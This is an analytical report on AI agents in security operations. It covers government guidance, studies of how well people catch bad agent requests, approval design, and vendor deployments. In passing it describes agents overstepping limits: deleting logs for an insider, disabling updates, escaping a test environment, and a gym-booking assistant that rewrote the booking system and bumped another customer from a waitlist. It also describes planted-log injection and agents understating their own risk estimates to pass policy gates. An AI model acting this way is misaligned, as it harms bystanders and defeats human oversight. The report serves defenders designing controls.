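In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking first whether something simpler would do the job.

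The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, so someone with little access of their own can use the agent to do things they couldn't do directly.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, the software checks the agent's permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on that answer after circumstances change.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
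- **Structural:** an error or a malicious instruction spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** so many agents contribute to a decision that nobody can work out what caused a mistake or who should answer for it.

In one of the agencies' invented examples, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every machine and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting logs that might have exposed the insider. The insider wasn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allowed the deletion. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. A request to an agent that manages a firewall could similarly combine a sensible block with the removal of an old one.

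The agencies want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse before an agent takes it. Such actions include system resets, deleting critical records and network egress (sending traffic out of the network). The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents agree first. For high stakes, they would also require a person's approval.

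The agencies don't say whether a one-hour block counts as low-risk, so the operator has to decide. They also advise that an uncertain agent should stop and pass the matter to a person, which they describe as failing safe. That makes sense for an agent about to delete records, but if an agent stops in the middle of an attack, the attack may continue while it waits for a person. The operator therefore has to decide for each action what happens if nobody answers.

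### Do the official positions conflict?

Two Australian documents from July 2026 seem more favourable to automation. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It was responding to an OpenAI test in which models, with some safeguards deliberately turned off, had broken out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the agency wants organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, require approval for high-impact actions, be able to reverse what an agent does, and allow more autonomy only as their confidence grows.

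The other document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, published on 6 July 2026, goes further. The agency tells large organisations to analyse logs from internet-facing services promptly and to use automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible".

The agency separately recommends considering AI, under human supervision, to help analyse the same logs, but it doesn't say that a language model should choose those responses. Wazuh's 180-second block on password guessing meets all three conditions without AI. So the documents are compatible if fixed rules handle the narrow cases, models help with the analysis, and people approve high-impact actions.

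Pre-approving an LLM agent's actions is a much weaker kind of approval than turning on a fixed rule. When an administrator turns on Wazuh's password rule, they approve both the block and the evidence that triggers it. If they instead let a model block "one outside address for an hour", they approve only the size of the block, and the model still picks the address.

Ordinary code can close most of this gap. If the gate also requires a set number of failed logins from the address, the administrator has again approved the evidence in advance. But the agent can then act alone only against attacks that somebody has already described in code. A person would still have to approve the response to unfamiliar attacks, which are a main reason for using a model.

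### How often people catch a bad request

The largest test of human approval comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

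An automatic classifier refused 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic, which sells the product, published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work. Even so, these two problems don't easily explain a gap this large. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would cover many firewall changes.

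People did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each.

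The plain wording may explain only part of the difference. People tend to miss rare problems, and Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, whereas more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were excessive. Wrong blocks from a good agent would also be rare, so reviewers may miss them too.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions the assistant asked them about, compared with 40 percent among people who had to approve everything. All the groups reported feeling firmly in control. Yan added some participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it gives little reason to think that an "ask a person" rule protects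 anyone by itself.

### Security analysts and a wrong verdict

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) is the closest evidence for a SOC because it tested 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Each analyst sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. Some saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, while a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so the researchers planted two mistakes in each analyst's set: a harmless email labeled malicious and a malicious email labeled harmless.

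| Email | Analysts who got it wrong, with the agent's verdict | Analysts who got it wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The wrong "harmless" verdicts clearly misled people. Bono concludes that analysts didn't accept the "malicious" verdicts uncritically, since the difference between 54 and 48 percent could easily be chance. But the sample was small, and the true effect could be as large as about 25 percentage points.

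The 54 percent itself is the greater worry for anyone who relies on analysts to stop wrong blocks. More than half of the analysts agreed with a wrong "malicious" verdict, the kind that leads to a block. They were about as likely to make this mistake without the agent, so it happened mainly because the emails were hard to judge, not because the analysts trusted a machine too much.

The payment scheme probably contributed. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email, with no deduction for errors. They would therefore earn more points on average by answering "malicious" whenever the probability that an email was malicious exceeded 20 percent. A SOC that praises analysts for stopping attacks, and never hears from the customers it blocks, gives them a similar incentive.

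Bono also recommends skipping human review of emails the agent calls harmless, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. This would save a lot of time. But 54 percent of the analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict caught the mistake, and skipping the review would remove that check. The proposal depends on the agent rarely missing an attack, and the models in Canale's simulation missed many.

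### Why bad requests get through

Part of the problem is the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying attention to what they are approving. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), SOC analysts already struggle with large numbers of alerts that vary in quality and lack context. Approval requests from an agent would add to their workload.

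Approval requests can also leave out the effects of an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had shown a command without showing what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). An iptables rule shown as an approval request has the same weakness, because it lists an address and a port but not the customers behind them.

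Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. Accountability may reduce the bias in a SOC. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two researchers worked as SOC analysts and then built an agent to investigate alerts. They point out that human analysts are unlikely to accept an AI's output unchecked because they have to close each ticket and answer for the decision. Bono's analysts were accountable only through their pay. However, accountability doesn't give a tired analyst more time or better information.

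A misled agent may also add true details about the network to an attacker's false diagnosis, which can make a bad request look convincing. Pasquini and colleagues warn that these details make the attacker's remedy more likely to get past a human reviewer or a second model, though they didn't test this on reviewers. An analyst shouldn't treat accurate details about the network as evidence that the proposed block is right.

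### What a reviewer needs to see

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists the choices that a designer of approval requests has to make, including what triggers a request, how much it covers, what information it shows and which answers it allows. Some existing tools let the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or reject it, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out. For the compromised laptop in the customer's office, a useful request might look like this:

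```
Address     198.51.100.20, office of a customer that uploads orders
Evidence    412 failed logins in 10 minutes, all for account "backup"
Effect      web-01 drops this address's traffic to port 22 for 1 hour
Also hit    23 successful order uploads from this address today
If we wait  about 41 more guesses a minute; none has succeeded so far
Narrower    lock the account "backup"; orders continue
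Undo        delete rule 118 on web-01
Answer      approve / edit / reject
```

An analyst can judge this in well under a minute. The line about order uploads shows who a block would harm, and the narrower option stops the attack on "backup" without one. If the analyst edits the action, the gate has to check the edited version too.

Ordinary code should fill in the address, the counts and the effect of the action in the approval request, because a model that misread the log would repeat its mistake there. The request should clearly label any text that the attacker could have written. The model's explanation should come last, or stay hidden until the analyst has looked at the evidence.

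The analyst's answer also has to reach the approval gate directly, because an attacker could forge one sent through a chat or ticket. Each approval should cover only the exact call the analyst saw, so that the agent can't change the IP address afterwards.

A team can measure whether its reviewers check requests carefully before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends inserting deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers answer in three seconds and approve the planted mistakes, the agent is in practice acting alone, even if its settings require approval.

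### When approval costs more than it saves

Reviewers also reject some correct blocks, and every correct block has to wait for them. Suppose a share p of the proposed blocks are right. Reviewers stop a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject a share r of the right ones. As before, A is the cost of a missed attack and B the cost of a wrong block. D is the extra damage an attacker does while the request waits. Approval is worth having when

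```
(1 − p) × c × B   >   p × ( r × A  +  (1 − r) × D )
```

Bono's trial gives rough values for c and r. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 46 percent of the wrong "malicious" ones and 12 percent of the right ones. They were sorting emails rather than approving blocks, so the results below are only illustrations.

If an agent proposes 100 blocks on outside addresses and 90 are right, reviewers would stop 4.6 of the 10 wrong blocks, which saves $9,200 if each wrong block costs $2,000. They would also reject 10.8 of the 90 right blocks, which costs $86,400 if each missed attack costs $8,000. Requiring approval therefore loses money in this example, even if the reviewers answer instantly. With these costs, it saves money only when fewer than about half of the proposals are right.

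If the agent instead isolates internal servers, and each wrong isolation costs $100,000, the same reviewers would save $460,000 and still lose $86,400. Approval is then worthwhile if waiting adds less than about $4,700 of damage to each real attack. But if a missed attack inside the network costs more than about $43,000, approval loses money again, because reviewers reject some blocks that would have stopped real attacks. The approval rule therefore can't be the same for all internal machines.

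### A policy for five actions

Many organisations have never written down what their agents may do. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, cites a survey in which 41 percent used generative AI for security under a strict policy and 39 percent used it informally with no policy. Zeltser proposes a table with a row for each kind of security work, showing how independently the AI may take each type of action, who is accountable for it, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible and when the permission expires. The autonomy levels depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it.

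For a company with the gate and the approval requests described above, a policy for five common actions could look like this:

| Action | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an address | The agent | No answer needed |
| Block one outside address for an hour | The agent, if code confirms the evidence; analysts get a notice | The block expires |
| Block an internal host | A person, except in listed emergencies | The request goes to a second person |
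| Block a network range | A person | Nothing changes |
| Remove a block early | A person | The block stays until it expires |

**Looking up an address** changes nothing on the network. According to rfxn's *action tiers*, the documentation for a server defense tool, a typical case takes 8 to 15 observation steps before the first defensive one. Having to approve each observation would wear out the analyst before the request that matters. The policy should still limit lookups that send data to outside services, because these can reveal what the company is investigating.

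**A one-hour block on one outside address** is easy to undo and usually affects few people, while delay gives the attacker more time. The tool that rfxn documents checks the address against a list of content delivery networks and other addresses to protect, then applies the block immediately and tells the operator afterwards. The agent should ask a person first if the address belongs to a customer, if many people appear to share it, or if the agent wants to renew the block. Otherwise, a wrong block does little enough harm that acting at once is better by the calculation above.

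Blocking an internal host can cut off an identity server or everyone who depends on a database, so a person should normally decide. The exceptions are for attacks that spread quickly. For example, if an ordinary employee's laptop starts encrypting shared files, the company could let the agent isolate it for ten minutes while asking an analyst whether to continue. The list of exceptions should name kinds of machine as well as kinds of attack, and leave out servers. The SOC software described in *automation maturity* similarly classes isolating a machine as one of the most consequential actions and allows it automatically only in cases that the customer has listed. Mobius is more permissive, since its automatic mode covers internal addresses unless the customer turns this off.

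**Blocking a range** of addresses always requires a person's approval, because the evidence rarely covers the whole range. A log that shows attacks from three addresses in a /24 is not evidence against the other 253. Waiting for approval is also less risky than it seems, because the agent can block the three attacking addresses individually in the meantime. For anything larger than a /24, the company could require two people to approve the block, since one tired analyst may not notice how much wider the range is.

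A person should approve **removing a block** before it expires. An attacker could use a forged customer complaint, or a planted log entry that calls the block a mistake, to persuade the agent to let them back in. The agent might agree because removing a block restores normal service and so looks harmless. The reviewer should see why the block exists and whether the attack has continued since. A wrongly blocked customer needs a quick answer, so the company should send these requests to the analyst on duty instead of leaving them in a queue. When a block expires, ordinary code can remove it without involving the agent or a person.

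Approval requirements can loosen as the agent builds a track record. Under Zeltser's scheme, an agent earns autonomy through its results, keeps it only until a set date, and can lose it after a certain number of mistakes. A significant change to the model also reopens the decision to grant autonomy, because the track record reflects the old model's performance.

A long run of approvals is poor evidence that the approval requirement can be loosened. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, found that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. It would be better to test whether reviewers catch planted mistakes and to check later whether past blocks were correct.

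## What has happened where such agents are deployed?

Companies that use these agents mostly let them investigate alerts, close false ones and draft changes. Fewer let them contain an attack without human approval. Much of the public evidence comes from the agents' developers and vendors, who report time savings far more often than mistakes.

### Agents in a mobile network's core

The 5G core is the set of central systems that connect a mobile operator's customers to the internet. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a team of agents that defends the core of a large operator. The security architect behind it, Willem Berroubache, names the company as Orange in CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026). (CNCF is a foundation that supports open-source software for running cloud systems.)

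A conventional anomaly detector scores the telemetry first, and only unusual events reach the language models. Five agents then divide the work:

- **Triage** classifies the event and decides whether the pattern is new.
- **Context** looks up the equipment involved, the network's layout and recent incidents.
- **Detection engineering** writes a rule to catch the pattern in future.
- **Response** proposes a containment action and estimates how much customer traffic it could affect.
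- **The reviewer** approves each proposal, rejects it or sends it to a person.

No agent may install a detection rule, contain a threat or change a firewall until the reviewer approves. The reviewer uses a language model, but its verdict comes from a separate policy program that doesn't use one.

InfoQ publishes a sample policy with the limits below. In it, "blast radius" means the share of customer traffic that an action could affect if it went wrong.

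| Action | Largest blast radius | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Install a detection rule | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Contain a threat | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Change a configuration | 0.3% | 0.8 |

A reversible action within these limits runs automatically, but the reviewer must first validate any configuration change. Actions on sensitive equipment always go to an analyst. According to CNCF, sensitive equipment means identity systems, the systems that control the platform, and anything that customers use directly or that is subject to compliance rules. The analyst receives the agents' reasoning in a chat program and can approve the action, dismiss it or investigate further.

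If an operator had 20 million customers who all used the network equally, an agent that blocked 0.2 percent of traffic could cut off 40,000 of them without asking anyone.

The policy program applies the limits consistently, but the agent that proposes an action also estimates its blast radius and its own confidence. An agent that underestimates the blast radius can therefore get a harmful action past the limits. Measuring the traffic through a machine would give a more reliable estimate of the blast radius than asking the agent. The confidence score may not help much either, because the small model in Canale's simulation stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer and would always meet the requirement for containment.

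InfoQ is also inconsistent about actions that exceed the limit. In the text they go to an analyst, but the sample policy rejects them automatically. The difference would matter in a severe attack that only a broad action could stop, because nobody would be asked to decide after an automatic rejection.

A second policy program checks approved changes before they reach the cluster of machines that runs the software. One of its checks addresses a mistake that InfoQ calls common. An agent asked to fix a connection problem may loosen an access rule until the problem disappears, without detecting that it has also let in other traffic. The sample check rejects access rules that name no permitted source. But it only counts the sources, so a rule that permits 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address, has one source and passes.

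### How the operator measured the 40 percent

InfoQ reports that the average times to detect and respond to an incident each fell by about 40 percent compared with the operator's previous system on the same classes of incident. These figures come from an internal benchmark and the operator's own incident records. The agents also wrote more than 80 detection rules, which people spot-checked. The human work needed for each new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes.

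InfoQ doesn't give the times or the number of incidents. A 40 percent cut could mean going from ten minutes to six or from ten hours to six, and only the first would help much against a fast intruder. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the language models, because the new system includes the anomaly detector and the extra detection rules. Some of the improvement may come from conventional software running rules that a model wrote days earlier. That would be a benefit of using models, but it wouldn't show that they make good decisions during an attack.

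The two accounts also differ on how far the deployment has progressed. InfoQ calls the design a "current production pattern", but in June 2026 CNCF described it as in active development, with a rollout underway. CNCF also gave faster detection and response as a goal. The 40 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how the system performed in an internal evaluation than of how it performs in long use across a whole network.

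In a sample message, one agent requests a detection rule with a false-positive rate of at most 0.5 percent. On a million harmless events, a rule at that limit would raise 5,000 false alarms. The anomaly detector and the other agents would have to filter these out before anyone could safely automate responses to the rule's alerts.

Berroubache underestimated the work needed to write good limits, especially on the blast radius, which took several rounds with the SOC. Berroubache would now also add a separate auditor to check whether each action had the expected effect. This could also change the measured response times, because a block that silently fails counts as a fast response if the clock stops when the software sends the command.

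### Elastic's rule for when to use a model

Elastic, which sells search and security software, runs a set of agents on its own security alerts. Elastic Security Labs' *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* (2026) says the agents judge whether an alert is real and recommend what to do, while analysts decide whether to act. The agents can close an alert without asking, but they don't block addresses or isolate machines.

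Elastic's rule is that "any check that can be resolved by a query should be a query". A database query gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't invent facts or follow instructions that an attacker planted in a log. When an alert involves an IP address, the software runs up to 16 queries to check whether the address belongs to the company's known infrastructure. If any query matches, the software closes the alert without calling a model.

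A query can still be wrong, and will be wrong in the same way every time. Elastic's example query closes an alert if someone made a low-risk login from the same address in the past 24 hours through Okta, a login service. It doesn't check whether that person is the user in the alert. Suppose an employee logs in from a hotel, and another guest, whose traffic comes from the same address, uses a password stolen from a different employee. The query would find the first login and close the alert about the second. Elastic lets the people who write detection rules choose which checks apply to each rule, so they could leave this one out where the risk is too high.

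For the remaining alerts, the software gathers information from more than 20 data sources and passes it to a triage agent. If the agent is highly confident that the alert is false, the software closes it. Otherwise, specialist agents for areas such as Windows or cloud accounts collect evidence, but they aren't allowed to say whether the activity is malicious. A final agent reads their reports and gives a verdict, which can also close the case. Elastic separates the fact-finding from the verdict so that one specialist's interpretation doesn't bias the final decision.

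According to Elastic, an investigation that took an analyst 30 minutes now takes less than 3. This is the time until the analyst gets a finished report, so it doesn't include the time the analyst then takes to read it and stop the attack.

### From 60 to 92 percent agreement

Few companies publish error rates for their agents, but Elastic reports in a separate account that its agents' verdicts originally matched the analysts' conclusions only about 60 percent of the time. The analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than investigating the alert themselves.

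Agreement later rose to 92 percent, with the same model, after Elastic gave the agents three new kinds of information: instructions from the people who wrote each detection rule, staff records (such as whether someone was about to leave the company), and analysts' decisions on the same rule over the past 30 days. This suggests that many of the errors came from missing information rather than poor reasoning. A blocking agent would probably also benefit from knowing which addresses belong to customers and which past blocks were mistakes.

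The 92 percent is still hard to interpret. It covers only cases that an analyst closed, so it leaves out any attack that a query or an agent dismissed before an analyst saw it. It also depends on how many alerts are false. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. A program that always answered "false positive" would agree with the analysts on 96 percent of those alerts and miss both true positives.

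After making these changes, Elastic added a button that closes a case and records that the AI was right. The button makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so it could raise the agreement rate even if the agents got no better. The agents also treat the analysts' past decisions as correct. If a tired analyst accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict, as nearly half of the analysts did in Bono's trial, they may use that decision as evidence the next time the rule fires.

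One of Elastic's agents looks for patterns in past cases and has no tools, so it can't run an attacker's command. Elastic says that the lack of tools means injected text can't override the agent's behaviour. But the agent reads details of the alert and comments on old cases, and the investigating agent reads what it writes, so a false explanation planted in an alert could still reach the investigating agent.

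### What large suppliers let their agents do

According to the large suppliers' documentation, most of their language-model agents can close alerts on their own but need a customer's permission to contain a threat. The documentation is weaker evidence of how well the agents perform.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent closes alerts it classifies as false and leaves those it classifies as real open for an analyst. It requires permission to read security data and manage alerts. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that the agent can handle about 80 percent of the alerts in a typical queue, which measures coverage, not accuracy. A second agent investigates confirmed attacks and recommends responses such as isolating a device. Both agents can start automatically, but security teams approve critical actions.

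An older FAQ from Microsoft says that six agents take only actions that can be undone, such as changing an alert's status. A wrongly closed alert is easy to reopen, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and any attack behind it may continue until then.

Other Microsoft features can act without approval. Vulnerability shielding protects machines that have known flaws until someone installs a fix. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), it is still in preview but on by default, and it applies controls automatically during an attack. Microsoft calls it "AI-based" but does not say that a language model chooses the controls. Another feature, described in Microsoft's *Configure attack disruption*, can contain devices without manual approval unless the customer excludes them. Even if a company requires approval for everything its agents recommend, another feature could still cut off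 a laptop automatically.

CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default, according to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*. Its prebuilt agents produce information, summaries and recommendations. As with Wazuh's Mobius, customers can let some actions run automatically and require approval for others.

Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* states that sensitive actions never run without a user's explicit approval. The company's *Key components and concepts* adds that customers can mark actions that change production systems as sensitive. The protection therefore depends on which actions are marked. If a customer adds a tool that blocks IP addresses and forgets to mark it as sensitive, the approval requirement may not cover it.

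Google is testing agents that contain threats. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* describes a preview in which agents gather and weigh the evidence, while fixed playbooks keep high-impact actions under an analyst's control. SecurityBrief reports that another Google agent already looks for threats that a customer's existing detection rules would miss, writes new rules, installs them automatically and then tests them on synthetic logs. These tests can show that a rule detects a simulated attack, but the customer would need to run the rule on ordinary traffic to find out how often it raises false alarms.

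The security company Blackpoint Cyber goes further than these defaults. Its SOC agent became generally available in July 2026, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes it as autonomously containing high-confidence identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. Identity threats are attacks that use someone's account, and the usual way to contain one is to disable the account or end its sessions.

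Automatically disabling an account can be safer than blocking an IP address, because an account normally belongs to one person. Disabling the wrong account might keep an employee out of their email for a morning, while blocking a shared address can shut out thousands of unrelated people. Administrators' accounts and accounts that software uses to connect to other systems are exceptions, because disabling one by mistake can stop a whole service.

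The suppliers' performance figures warrant more caution than their descriptions of which actions need approval. CrowdStrike advertises more than 98 percent accuracy in triage, measured as agreement with its own expert analysts. Its claim of a 90 percent cut in response time comes from a customer's own assessment. Google's 60 seconds and Elastic's 3 minutes are the times their agents take to analyse an alert, not to contain an attack.

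### An agent that booked a gym class

In August 2026, Australia's cyber agency responded to a case in which an AI assistant carried out its user's request in a way the user hadn't approved. The case did not involve a security tool. According to Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant was trying to reserve classes at an Australian gym. It changed the booking system to book further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

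The customer who lost a place wasn't part of the conversation, much like a stranger whose IP address an agent blocks. The agent couldn't undo the removal, and Technology Decisions doesn't report whether the gym later restored the customer's place. It also doesn't report what access the agent used, so it is unclear from this case which permission or check would have prevented the harm.

The agency connected the case to specification gaming, in which an AI system achieves a stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. In the password case, for example, an agent told to "Make the failed logins stop" could have turned off SSH on the web server. The failed logins would have ended, but the administrators would have lost their usual way to log in and repair the server. A gate that allows only temporary blocks on single addresses would prevent the agent from turning off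 SSH.

The booking case harmed a real bystander, whereas the DNS change in the Ghostjacking demonstration was part of a researchers' test. But one case is not enough to estimate how often such harm happens. The larger collections of incidents, such as the 290 reports of damaged files, concern agents that work on people's own computers, not on a company's firewall.

### Which figures are missing

The most important figure missing from the accounts of Orange's system is the share of automatic blocks that hit harmless targets. High accuracy on alerts doesn't mean this share is low, because when attacks are rare, even an accurate agent can block mostly harmless targets.

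Counting reversed blocks would underestimate the number of wrong blocks, because a one-hour block usually expires before a customer complains. An operator would have to check a random sample of all blocks, including those nobody questioned. If a check of 300 found no mistakes, the true rate of wrong blocks would probably be below 1 percent.

Operators could also publish near misses, meaning harmful actions that a reviewer or a gate stopped. Orange already has some of this data, since its monitoring records how often the reviewer executes an action, rejects it or sends it to a person, according to CNCF. Someone would still have to check a sample of the rejected actions, since some may have been correct.

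TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* suggests that companies trying Microsoft's agents measure false positives, investigation accuracy, the time analysts spend on reviews, and the share of recommendations that need correcting. The last measure would capture only the near misses that analysts notice.

Comparisons with conventional automation are also missing. Orange compared its agents with an earlier system that differed in several ways, and Elastic's 30 minutes is how long a person needed. A fairer test would send the same alerts to an agent and to a set of fixed rules, let only one act, and record what each would have blocked. The operator could mix in simulated attacks to see what each misses.

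Elastic could start by counting how many alerts its queries close and how many need a model, then have analysts check a sample of each group. If the queries handle most alerts correctly, the model's value lies in the few that remain, and Elastic could judge it on those.
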